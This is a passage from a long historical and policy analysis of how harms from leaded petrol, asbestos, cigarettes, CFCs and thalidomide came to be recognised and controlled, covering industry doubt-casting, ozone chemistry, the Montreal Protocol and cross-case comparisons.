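A policymaker who listens to two scientists therefore receives a surplus of 4 recoveries from them and a surplus of 4.7 failures from the propagandist, so he drifts towards the wrong answer. If he listens to three, he receives a surplus of 6 recoveries against the same 4.7 failures and slowly learns the truth. More research makes him easier to mislead unless he also follows more of it. If the number of scientists doubles to twenty, the propagandist has twice as many results to choose from, and the policymaker has to listen to five scientists to learn the truth.

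The model assumes that policymakers take every result at face value, though a policymaker who knew that someone had selected the studies could discount them. The model also counts the same study twice if it is misleading by chance, once when the scientist reports it and once when the propagandist does. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern remained.

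They also gave the propagandist a research budget. He did best by running the smallest possible studies and publishing only the failures. If he tested the treatment in the example on 1,000 patients, treating each patient as a separate study, he could publish about 400 reports in which it never worked. However, publicising other researchers' studies that failed by chance is often cheaper and harder to detect. Journalists can have a similar but weaker effect. When they reported one study from each side in every round, policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than if they had seen two studies picked at random.

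The remedy is to fund a few large studies, or to combine small ones before publishing them. But by the model's logic, selective sharing should have worked poorly for smoking and lung cancer, because the link was so strong and the main studies so large that few genuine results pointed the other way. The puzzling figures on inhaling were a rare exception. Selective sharing suits second-hand smoke much better, because living with a smoker raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by only about a quarter, which a small study can easily miss. The companies set up a Center for Indoor Air Research to pay for studies of second-hand smoke, and designed it to hide their involvement.

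### Funding honest scientists

Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner describe a subtler strategy in *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017). Scientists in the same field often use different methods for good reasons, and some methods tend to give results that a company likes. The company can fund the scientists who already use those methods. They then publish more and train more students, and the field gradually fills with people who use the same methods.

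Holman and Bruner's example is a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Researchers who judged the drugs by whether they steadied the heartbeat found that they worked very well. Researchers who counted deaths eventually found that the drugs were killing patients. Industry had funded only the first kind of study.

An invented example shows how fast this can happen, even if nobody changes their mind or takes a bribe. Suppose 50 laboratories measure heartbeats, 50 count deaths, and company money lets the first group publish twice as many papers as the second. The first group then produces two-thirds of all papers. If universities fill posts in proportion to papers published, two-thirds of the next generation of laboratories will measure heartbeats, and with the same funding they will publish 80 per cent of the papers.

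Holman and Bruner argue that replacing company money with public money can make the bias worse unless it comes with other rules. In the example, a public agency that rewarded scientists with long publication records would give most of its money to the laboratories that the company had already helped.

### *Merchants of Doubt*

Oreskes and Conway named the "tobacco strategy" in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They argue that opponents of regulation, including some of the same people, reused it against the evidence on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, oversaw medical research grants for the cigarette maker R. J. Reynolds and later helped found an institute that disputed global warming. Fred Singer, another physicist, challenged the evidence on acid rain, ozone, second-hand smoke and climate.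 Oreskes and Conway attribute the two men's actions less to money than to a Cold War belief that regulation threatened political freedom.

The careers of these men show how the method spread, but not how well it worked each time. Governments still agreed a treaty to protect the ozone layer, and DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support limits on them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) extends the comparison to technology companies and warns that calls for more evidence are often a pretext for delay.

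Calls for more research can also be right. In 1925 Edsall asked for a long study of leaded petrol, and a proper one might have saved decades of delay. It helps to ask whether the people demanding more evidence say what would satisfy them. The tobacco companies maintained that the question was open for more than forty years, while the evidence against them kept growing.

### How much delay did the campaign cause?

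Weatherall and colleagues say their model shows what such a campaign could do, and they rely on Oreskes and Conway's history for the claim that the tobacco companies' campaign had this effect. They accept that smoking might have declined slowly even without the campaign. Doctors and legislators smoked too, the companies gave politicians money, and tobacco taxes were a large source of government income. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, adds that government, universities and health organizations preferred to keep funding research rather than act on it.

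Addiction would have kept many people smoking even if they had fully accepted the 1964 report. But that addiction was partly tied to the companies' conduct, since Kessler found that they had designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to sustain it while publicly denying that it existed.

The campaign began in January 1954 and Kessler dated the scientific consensus to 1964, so the campaign delayed agreement among scientists by ten years at most. The delay was probably much shorter, because the studies that followed smokers until they died would have taken years anyway.

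The campaign had more opportunity to delay action after 1964, since consumption per adult did not halve until around 2000. Estimating how much of those 36 years was due to the campaign would require a similar country where people smoked but the companies did not campaign. Such a country would be hard to find, because the companies also set up an international committee to coordinate their defence in all their major markets. An internal British American Tobacco document described the committee's aim as "throwing up a smoke screen".

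## Why were CFCs controlled thirteen years after the first warning?

The makers of CFCs also tried to keep the evidence in doubt, but they held off an international agreement for only thirteen years. In 1987 governments agreed to halve production of the main gases, before anyone had proved that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer. The agreement could easily have taken longer. As late as 1984, official estimates of the damage were falling, the largest manufacturer had given up on substitutes, and hardly anyone had noticed that ozone was disappearing over Antarctica.

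### Why CFCs reach the ozone layer

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, methyl chloride or sulphur dioxide, so a leak could poison a household or start a fire. CFCs, compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, don't burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers later also sold them for spray cans, cleaning electronic parts and blowing the bubbles in foam. By 1972 about a billion pounds (450,000 tonnes) of CFCs were escaping into the air every year, according to a DuPont letter quoted in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

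CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and rain does not wash them out. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, give average lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, the two most widely used. That leaves plenty of time for winds to carry them into the stratosphere, the layer of air that contains most of the world's ozone. High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light is strong enough to split the molecules and release chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

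1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂). In the second, the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, and the two oxygen atoms pair up. This releases the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another ozone molecule. The second reaction also uses up a loose oxygen atom that could otherwise have helped form new ozone.

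One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way, so a trace gas can thin the whole layer. The cycle pauses when chlorine combines with other gases to form hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate, neither of which attacks ozone. These two compounds normally hold most of the chlorine in the lower stratosphere. Chemists in the 1970s knew this, and it was one reason they expected slow, modest losses.

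### The warning of 1974

James Lovelock, a British scientist, invented an instrument that could measure tiny traces of CFCs in air. In the early 1970s he found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. He thought they would be useful for tracking winds, and wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. DuPont was less sure, and in 1972 it invited other manufacturers to discuss where the gases went. Nineteen companies set up a research fund that eventually spent at least $20 million.

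Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, studied what would eventually break CFCs down. In June 1974 they predicted in *Nature* that ultraviolet light would do so in the stratosphere and that the chlorine released would destroy ozone. Nobody had observed any loss of ozone, so their case rested on Lovelock's measurements and on reactions that chemists could study in a laboratory.

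Other scientists were ready to check the idea because they had spent several years debating whether exhaust from supersonic airliners would damage ozone through a similar cycle. A US government study of the aircraft reported in 1975 that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone six times as efficiently as the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust.

Molina and Rowland also went to the press. They warned that losing even 10 per cent of the ozone could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a boycott and a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant.

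### The aerosol ban

The aerosol industry responded with personal attacks and full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. DuPont was more restrained and asked Congress to wait two or three years for better research. A company spokesman said that businesses connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont also promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". Kehoe had made a similar promise about leaded petrol in 1925.

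Customers began avoiding CFC sprays before the research was finished. In 1975 the household products company SC Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and then advertised the change. Other companies followed. Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and New York required labels on them. Federal agencies proposed a national ban on non-essential uses in 1977 and adopted it in 1978, by which time almost every American company had switched.

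Banning a product on the strength of a prediction was unusual, particularly as scientists did not expect noticeable ozone losses until the middle of the twenty-first century. But the ban was also cheap, even though sprays accounted for about 58 per cent of CFC sales in 1976. People could still buy deodorant, and other propellants cost so much less than CFCs that Mexico's aerosol industry later switched voluntarily. In most of Europe, where governments did not force the change, companies kept filling spray cans with CFCs, although they sold CFC-free versions of the same products in the United States.

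### How nearly everyone missed the hole

The aerosol ban ended the use that people knew about, and public interest faded. Sales of CFCs for refrigerators, car air conditioning and foam kept growing, and by the mid-1980s they had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales.

The scientific case seemed to be getting weaker too. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 per cent, which led the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to propose wider limits in 1980. As chemists remeasured the reaction rates, the Academy revised its forecast, and by 1983 it expected a loss of only 2 to 4 per cent. The Reagan administration had little enthusiasm for new rules anyway. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. It had spent about $70 million on that research in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

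Meanwhile ozone was already falling over Antarctica. In 1981 Japanese, British and other research stations there recorded levels about 20 per cent below normal. None published the readings or asked the others whether they had seen the same thing. An American satellite, Nimbus 7, registered low ozone the next year, but its data-processing software flagged extremely low values as possible errors, and the team was still checking them in 1985. Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, reported low readings from his station in 1984, but Andersen and colleagues write that Chubachi's team did not appreciate what it had found. The scientists most involved in ozone policy weren't following the Antarctic data, because they had no theoretical reason to look there.

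In May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone over their station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units, a typical amount, in the 1960s to around 200. At ground-level pressure, 300 units of ozone would form a layer 3 millimetres thick. The team blamed CFCs, and Farman said so confidently to reporters, although they had no proof. He was right, but a critic in 1985 could fairly have objected that the accepted chemistry did not allow losses on this scale.

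### The chemistry that the models lacked

The models of the time calculated reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, the important reactions happen on the surfaces of cloud particles.

A ring of strong winds called the polar vortex circles Antarctica in winter and traps the air inside, which cools in the darkness to about −80 °C. At that temperature thin clouds of ice and nitric acid form in the stratosphere, where the air is normally too dry for clouds. The two compounds that keep chlorine away from ozone then react on the particles:

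HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) builds up in the dark, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the cloud particles. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which all begin destroying ozone within a few weeks of each other. Because so much nitrogen is held in the cloud particles, the chlorine is slow to return to its harmless form.

Another difficulty was that the second step of the ordinary cycle needs loose oxygen atoms, and the low spring sun produces very few of them. In 1987 Luisa and Mario Molina showed how the cycle could run without them. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide join, and sunlight breaks up the pair, freeing both chlorine atoms. By then Susan Solomon and other chemists had proposed that reactions on the clouds released the chlorine.

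In August and September 1987, researchers flew instruments into the hole and found large amounts of chlorine monoxide there, as the theory required. By the time they announced the result, governments had already signed the treaty.

### Why governments signed in 1987

Governments had begun negotiating before they knew about the ozone hole. In March 1985 they agreed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit any gas. The Montreal Protocol, signed by 24 countries and the European Commission on 16 September 1987, required a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs by about the end of the century and a freeze on halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers.

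The usual explanations for this success are fear of skin cancer, the small number of producers, available substitutes, trade rules and DuPont's change of mind. The first two helped, but both had existed since 1974, so they can't explain why governments acted in 1987 and not in 1983. Skin cancer gave people a personal reason to care about an invisible gas. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated production, and DuPont alone had almost a quarter of the world's capacity, so negotiators had only a few companies to persuade.

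The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole does fit the timing. Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger more than a scientific one, since researchers were still arguing about whether chlorine or natural changes in the weather had caused the hole. But it had shown that forecasts could badly underestimate ozone loss, which made it much harder after 1985 to argue that there was plenty of time to wait for better models.

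Substitutes made the cuts affordable. In 1987 an EPA team estimated that replacement chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, while DuPont projected five to ten times. Either increase would have added little to what a customer paid. If a $500 refrigerator contained a kilogram of CFCs in its cooling circuit and insulation, at about $1.50 a kilogram, a replacement costing ten times as much would add only $13.50 to the price, or less than 3 per cent. The main expense was redesigning equipment, which manufacturers could fit into their normal cycle of new models if they had enough notice.

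After the signing, the trade rules mattered most. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so a producer gained little by moving to one, and a country that stayed out risked losing supplies and customers. Poorer countries had pointed out that they had done little to cause the problem, and in 1990 richer countries set up a fund to pay the poorer countries' extra costs. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the treaty.

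### DuPont's change of mind

In 1986 DuPont broke with the other producers and came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs. People still disagree about why.

By its own account, DuPont followed the science. It hired an atmospheric scientist, Mack McFarland, in the early 1980s. In June 1986 he and a colleague, Joe Steed, ran the latest models with realistic growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every case. They advised a cap on production, and management agreed. In March 1988 an international panel that included McFarland reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its officials later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week.

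Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, think the company's commercial interests did much to shape the treaty. The aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity, and CFCs had earned poor profits ever since. The substitutes were harder to make, so DuPont would face fewer competitors and could charge more. But no customer would pay the higher price while CFCs were legal, so only governments could create a market for the substitutes. DuPont also expected strict American rules if it did nothing, and preferred a milder treaty that would bind its European rivals as well. If the company had already decided in 1986 to move to other chemicals, nobody needed to discuss money in March 1988.

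The commercial argument explains why DuPont was able to change sides, but it doesn't explain the timing as well. CFCs were just as unprofitable in the early 1980s, and DuPont's chemists had already identified substitutes, yet the company stopped developing them when the forecasts of ozone loss fell. It started again when the danger looked greater and regulation more likely. But DuPont did not simply follow the evidence, because in 1987 it still maintained in public that the science justified a limit on growth but not an immediate cut.

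Some sceptics even claimed that chemical companies had invented the ozone scare so that they could replace products whose patents were running out. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that DuPont resisted regulation for twelve years and abandoned the substitutes halfway through that period.

DuPont profited less from the controls than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, and Congress taxed the extra profits on the remaining CFCs. By 2017, only about 15 per cent of former CFC uses had moved to new fluorinated gases.

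### What the treaty prevented

The 1987 treaty was too weak to solve the problem by itself. Its members strengthened it repeatedly as the evidence improved, and in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, with more time for developing countries.

Modellers have estimated the treaty's effect by simulating a "world avoided" in which production kept growing at its pre-treaty rate. By the middle of this century, that world loses much of its ozone everywhere. The EPA estimates from its own modelling that the treaty, if countries carry it out fully, will prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer and about 1.6 million deaths from it in the United States alone. These figures are best read as an upper estimate because they assume that governments would have kept doing nothing for decades while the ozone layer visibly collapsed.

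Willi and colleagues, who include DuPont's former scientist McFarland, calculated what would have happened if every country had begun replacing CFCs in 1975 with technology available then or soon afterwards. The peak level of ozone-destroying chemicals would have been about 20 per cent lower over the middle latitudes and 30 per cent lower over the poles. Even this fast response would not have prevented the Antarctic hole, because long-lived CFCs released before the warning were already rising through the atmosphere, but the hole would have been smaller and would have closed about 25 years sooner.

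### How monitoring caught illicit CFC-11

Countries reported almost no CFC production after 2010, but scientists kept measuring the gases in the air. They could check the reports because they knew how quickly the atmosphere removes each gas. The atmosphere holds roughly 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and destroys about 2 per cent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. Without new emissions the total would fall by that amount, so if it falls by only 35,000 tonnes, 65,000 tonnes must have been emitted.

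Old refrigerators and insulating foam still leaked the gas, but these emissions should have declined as they emptied. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions had risen instead, which pointed to new production. Scientists then used measurements taken downwind to trace at least half of the unexpected emissions to one region, according to NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. The main sources were factories in north-eastern China, and the emissions have fallen sharply since 2018, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023).

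This worked because the right part of the world had monitoring stations. Large areas, especially in the global South, have none nearby. When the treaty's members met in Kigali in November 2026, they discussed adding stations but could not agree on how to run them, the Ozone Secretariat reports. They also discussed another gas, HFC-23, whose measured levels still don't match what countries declare.

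### The trouble with the substitutes

The chemical industry first replaced CFCs with similar compounds called HCFCs, which mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere but still do some damage there. It then moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

The industry had some warning of this. The atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had shown in 1975 that CFCs trap heat, and people were already raising concerns about HFCs' contribution to global warming when companies raced to build the first HFC factories in the late 1980s. Replacing CFCs still helped the climate overall, because CFCs trap even more heat and many former users now need no fluorinated gas. But by 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year.

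That year the treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires most countries to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent between 2036 and 2047. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) projects that the amendment will avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. World production of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. The members already had a system for phasing out gases and paying for substitutes, so they did not have to negotiate a new one.

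### The ozone layer in 2026

Ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. The last full scientific assessment, in 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next one, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, is due for full release at the end of this year. It will also examine how spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect ozone.

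The hole's size varies too much from year to year to show progress on its own. In 2025 the hole was one of the smallest in decades. WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin No. 4* (2026) reports a maximum ozone shortfall of 36.7 million tonnes that year, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, covering about 25 million square kilometres on average at the height of the season. NOAA (2026) quotes an estimate that this hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

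A gap in the treaty is slowing the ozone layer's recovery. The treaty's limits do not cover ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that this use would decline and that only 0.5 per cent of the chemicals would escape. Instead, the use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent escapes. Emissions are therefore roughly 19 times what they would be if use had stayed level and only 0.5 per cent escaped. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at current rates the leaks will delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

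## What separated quick recognition from slow recognition?

CFCs were the quickest of the four cases, taking thirteen years from the first warning to the treaty. The response to the sedative thalidomide was much quicker. The German company Chemie Grünenthal put it on sale in 1957, doctors linked it to birth defects in 1961, and sellers began withdrawing it within weeks.

### Thalidomide

*Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children. Companies sold it in 46 countries, and many doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug damages an embryo only between about 20 and 36 days after fertilization. Many of the affected children had phocomelia, in which the hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk.

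Birth comes about 38 weeks after fertilization, so the latency of thalidomide's harm was only about eight months. Phocomelia was also rare enough to be a signature effect. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* recounts that people first suggested inherited disease, pollution or nuclear radiation as the cause. Then Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently connected the deformities to the drug. The wave of deformed births ended after the drug was withdrawn, confirming the connection.

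They managed this without the usual evidence that harm rises with dose, because the timing of the dose mattered far more than its size. *Peripheral Nerve Dysfunction in Middle-Aged Subjects Born with Thalidomide Embryopathy* reports that the damage did not increase with the amount taken, and that one tablet on the wrong day could be enough to cause it.

Even so, four years passed before anyone made the connection. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* dates the first isolated case to 1956, before the drug was generally on sale. The discovery depended on two alert doctors, and many countries had no agency to monitor drugs until afterwards.

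The United States did not approve thalidomide in those years. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed it for the Food and Drug Administration, worried about reports of nerve damage in patients and about possible effects on pregnancy. She did not have to prove that it harmed babies, because American law already required a company to show that a drug was safe before selling it. Henderson had wanted the same rule for leaded petrol.

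### Where the time went

The table below lists the three delays for each product in round figures. The asbestos row refers to lung scarring, which experts accepted that asbestos caused long before they accepted that it caused cancer.

| Product | Before suspicion | Before proof | Before control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Under 2 years | 50 years | None in the US |
| Asbestos | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years or more |
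| Cigarettes | 30 years | Up to 25 years | 6 years to the US law against broadcast advertising, 36 until US consumption per adult halved |
| CFCs | 40 years | 11 to 14 years | None |
| Thalidomide | 4 years | Months | None |

With leaded petrol, nearly all the delay came from proving the harm. With asbestos, the longest delay came after the harm was proved, and with CFCs and thalidomide it came before anyone suspected harm. A condition that shortens one of these delays may therefore not shorten the others.

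The figures also depend on which warning is counted as the first. Proof of smoking's harm took 25 years from Müller's German study of 1939, but at most 14 years from the British and American studies of 1950, about the same as for CFCs.

### The conditions compared

| Condition | Leaded petrol | Asbestos | Cigarettes | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Only for large doses | Partly for scarring, not for cancer | No | Yes, before anyone saw damage |
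| Measured exposure | No true baseline until the 1960s | Years in the job | Cigarettes a day | Gas in the air, from the early 1970s |
| Attribution: rival causes | Old paint, family background | Tuberculosis, smoking | Exhaust, road tar, genes | Natural changes in the weather |
| Latency | A few years, but only tests reveal the harm | 10 to 40 years | Decades | Decades |
| Signature effect | None | Mesothelioma | None | The ozone hole, from 1985 |
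| Independent research | Very little for 40 years | Little before the 1950s | Strong from 1950 | Strong from 1974 |
| Industry resistance | Strong | Strong | Strong, and the longest | Strong until 1986 |
| Profitable substitute | Alcohol, but not for the makers of lead | Mineral wool, for some uses | None | Yes, once governments limited CFCs |
| Who bore the harm | Mainly children | Mainly workers | Smokers and those around them | Everyone |

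Five products can't show that a condition is necessary or sufficient for quick recognition, because a sixth might be different. But a single counterexample can refute such a claim, and these cases include many.

### Conditions that mostly affected proof

People had known since antiquity that lead is poisonous. France, Belgium and Austria restricted white lead in indoor paint around 1909, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, fourteen years before leaded petrol went on sale. That knowledge did little to speed up control of the fuel, because it concerned obvious illness from large doses. It may even have misled doctors about what to look for. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing synthesis of its 2001 volume, describes a similar problem with asbestos and radiation, where doctors' concern with immediate illness shaped the safety standards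 and slow effects got less attention.

Experts accepted that cigarettes and thalidomide were harmful without knowing how either did its damage. As late as 2015, Vargesson still described how thalidomide harms the embryo as unclear. Knowing the mechanism is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove harm. It matters more before any harm has appeared, when a warning has to rest on a mechanism or on a close resemblance to a known hazard. Molina and Rowland could not have warned about CFCs without knowing the mechanism.

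**Measured exposure** is the only condition that looks necessary for proof in every case, partly because attributing harm to a product logically requires comparing people, places or times with more and less of it. Merewether used workers' years in the job to measure exposure to asbestos, Doll and Hill asked patients how much they smoked, and Needleman measured the lead in children's teeth. Kehoe had no unexposed group, which explains much of the fifty-year delay in recognising the harm from leaded petrol.

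Even a dramatic harm can take decades to explain. Coho salmon had been dying in large numbers in city streams in the American Pacific Northwest for decades, and people suspected something that rain washed off the roads. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* (Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci, 2026) describes how researchers traced the deaths to a compound that forms when a tyre preservative reacts with ozone. Manufacturers had never added that compound to anything, so nobody had a reason to look for it.

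Recognizing a slow harm requires someone to record the harm as well as measure exposure. At any time after 1898, asbestos firms could have listed who worked in the dust and for how long, but nobody compared such a list with death certificates.

**Attribution.** Proving a harm largely consists of attributing it to a cause, which is harder when the effect is small or has many other possible causes. The extra risk from smoking was too large for anything else to explain, whereas family background could plausibly explain the lower IQs linked to lead. Scientists still proved lead's effect, but proving a small effect takes many more studies.

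**Latency.** When regulators insist on seeing the harm itself, they have to wait at least as long as it takes to appear. No study could have measured the cancer risk of thirty years' smoking in people who had smoked for ten. Governments avoided this wait with CFCs by acting on the chemistry and on measurements of the gases and the ozone, so they limited CFCs decades before most of the expected skin cancers. But a short latency did not guarantee quick proof. Lead can lower a child's test scores within a few years, yet proving that took half a century.

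**Signature effect.** Mesothelioma is a signature effect of asbestos, and most experts accepted the link within about four years of Wagner's paper, although people had been mining asbestos on a large scale for eighty years. The ozone hole was also a signature effect in a sense, because nobody had recorded such low ozone levels before, and scientists tied it firmly to CFCs in about three years. Scientists proved the harms of smoking and lead without a signature effect. A signature effect also doesn't ensure control, since world asbestos production kept growing for twelve years after experts accepted the mesothelioma evidence.

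A signature effect can also draw attention away from more common harms, such as the lung cancers that asbestos causes. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion*, the last chapter of its 2013 volume, uses the term "harm expansion" for the way a product's first proven harm usually turns out to be only part of the damage. Lead, for example, also causes heart disease in adults. The harm also often occurs at lower doses than anyone first thought.

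**Independent research.** The 2001 synthesis calls independent information about risk "a necessary, if not sufficient, condition" of trustworthy regulation. The four cases support this if independence means freedom to publish and not only separate funding. Doll studied asbestos workers at their employer's request but published his results against the directors' wishes. The history of asbestos after 1964 shows that good independent research is not enough to bring a hazard under control.

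Without such research, officials can take a lack of evidence of harm as a sign of safety. Vets identified BSE ("mad cow disease") in British cattle in 1986. The government kept citing a lack of evidence that it endangered people, but according to the European Environment Agency, nobody had surveyed how many infected, healthy-looking cattle were entering the food supply. Research on whether cows passed the disease to their calves began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did.

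### Conditions that mostly affected control

The makers of all four products resisted, so resistance alone can't explain why some cases were slower than others. DuPont opposed limits on CFCs for twelve years, and governments still signed a treaty in the thirteenth, so fairly quick control is possible without a cooperative industry. We can't tell from these cases whether cooperation would be enough, because none of the four industries cooperated from the start.

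Having few producers had mixed effects. In its 2013 chapter, the European Environment Agency argues that near-monopolies in leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs prolonged the harm by discouraging alternatives. That is plausible for lead, but the small number of CFC producers also made the Montreal Protocol easier to negotiate. A dominant product may be harder to challenge at first but easier to remove once its makers stop resisting.

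A substitute helped more when the companies selling the harmful product expected to profit from it. DuPont expected to profit from the replacements for CFCs, whereas the companies that held the lead patents did not want to sell alcohol instead. Alcohol was available as a workable substitute for lead, and mineral wool for asbestos, decades before governments controlled either material.

The old manufacturer did not have to profit from the change either. Grünenthal had nothing comparable to gain from withdrawing thalidomide, and American regulators removed lead from petrol even though Ethyl lost business. In both cases customers could switch fairly easily. Doctors could prescribe another sedative the next day, and drivers could buy unleaded fuel for their new cars. Smokers had no safer cigarette to switch to, although some were marketed as safer.

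Prices also affect which substitutes seem workable. The European Environment Agency argues that asbestos and CFCs had an unfair advantage because their prices left out the damage they did, and the same reasoning applies to lead. At the lower alcohol prices a Ford correspondent gave in 1925, an alcohol blend cost 1 to 3 cents more per gallon than leaded petrol. If sellers of leaded petrol had been liable for harm worth more than 3 cents a gallon, the alcohol blend would have been cheaper.

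CFCs threatened everyone, including voters and company directors in rich countries, while asbestos mainly killed workers. This fits the faster response to CFCs. But harm to powerful people is not enough to ensure quick control, since smoking also killed doctors, legislators and executives and was still controlled slowly.

In the 1990s, vultures in South Asia began dying after eating the carcasses of cattle that farmers had treated with diclofenac, a painkiller. Some species declined by up to 99 per cent. Once researchers had found the cause, India, Nepal and Pakistan banned its veterinary use fairly quickly, in 2006. Farmers could still treat their cattle with meloxicam, another painkiller, which was safe for the birds.

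Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci contrast this with tributyltin, a chemical in ships' paint that made female sea snails grow male organs and become sterile. A worldwide ban did not take effect until 2003–2008. France had acted in 1982, mainly because the paint was also deforming oysters and threatening the oyster industry. A faster response is more likely when those harmed are organized and can put a price on their losses.

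Controls often hurt a small, easily identified group of people, which gives them a strong reason to fight. *Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans* finds no significant effect on national income from the bans, but a regional study in the paper found a temporary fall in local employment. However, countries may have waited until they used little asbestos before banning it, so an earlier ban could have cost more.

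### Evidence from larger groups of hazards

Medicines provide the best check on these comparisons. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched drug registers and the medical literature for prescription drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of side effects. The median time was 8 years from launch to the first published report of harm, and 6 years from that report to the first withdrawal. The second period includes both the delay in proving the harm and the delay in controlling it.

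Drugs whose side effects were noticed quickly were not withdrawn any faster after that. We would expect this if the conditions that lead people to suspect a harm differ from those that lead them to control it. Reports of individual patients were the best available evidence for 71 per cent of the withdrawals, so regulators often acted on far weaker evidence than they demanded for lead or tobacco. Their decisions also varied between countries. Only 43 of the 462 drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country, although Onakpoya and colleagues did not know every country where each drug had been sold.

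For drugs launched after 1960, the two medians were 4 and 3 years. Some of that improvement is probably real, but some comes from the method. The study could include a drug launched in 2005 only if it was withdrawn within about nine years, so slower recent cases are missing. It also leaves out harmful drugs that were never withdrawn.

Comparisons between countries suggest that how quickly a government acts depends heavily on the product. *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations* (Coad, Biggi and Giuliani, 2021) compiles the years in which countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, the pesticide DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and required drivers to wear seatbelts. Richer countries were often no quicker, and a country that acted early on one of these was not much more likely to act early on another. If some governments were simply more cautious than others, the same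 countries should have led each time.

Control can be slow even when the evidence is good and a legal procedure exists. New Zealand had strong local research on lead and children's health in 1988 but did not finish removing lead from petrol until 1996. *Rationale for Environmental Hygiene towards global protection of fetuses and young children* reports that, under the European Union's chemicals law, an average of about seven years pass between the official listing of a substance as a very high concern and its phase-out (6.5 years for substances listed in 2008–2010 and 7.7 years for those listed in 2011–2013).

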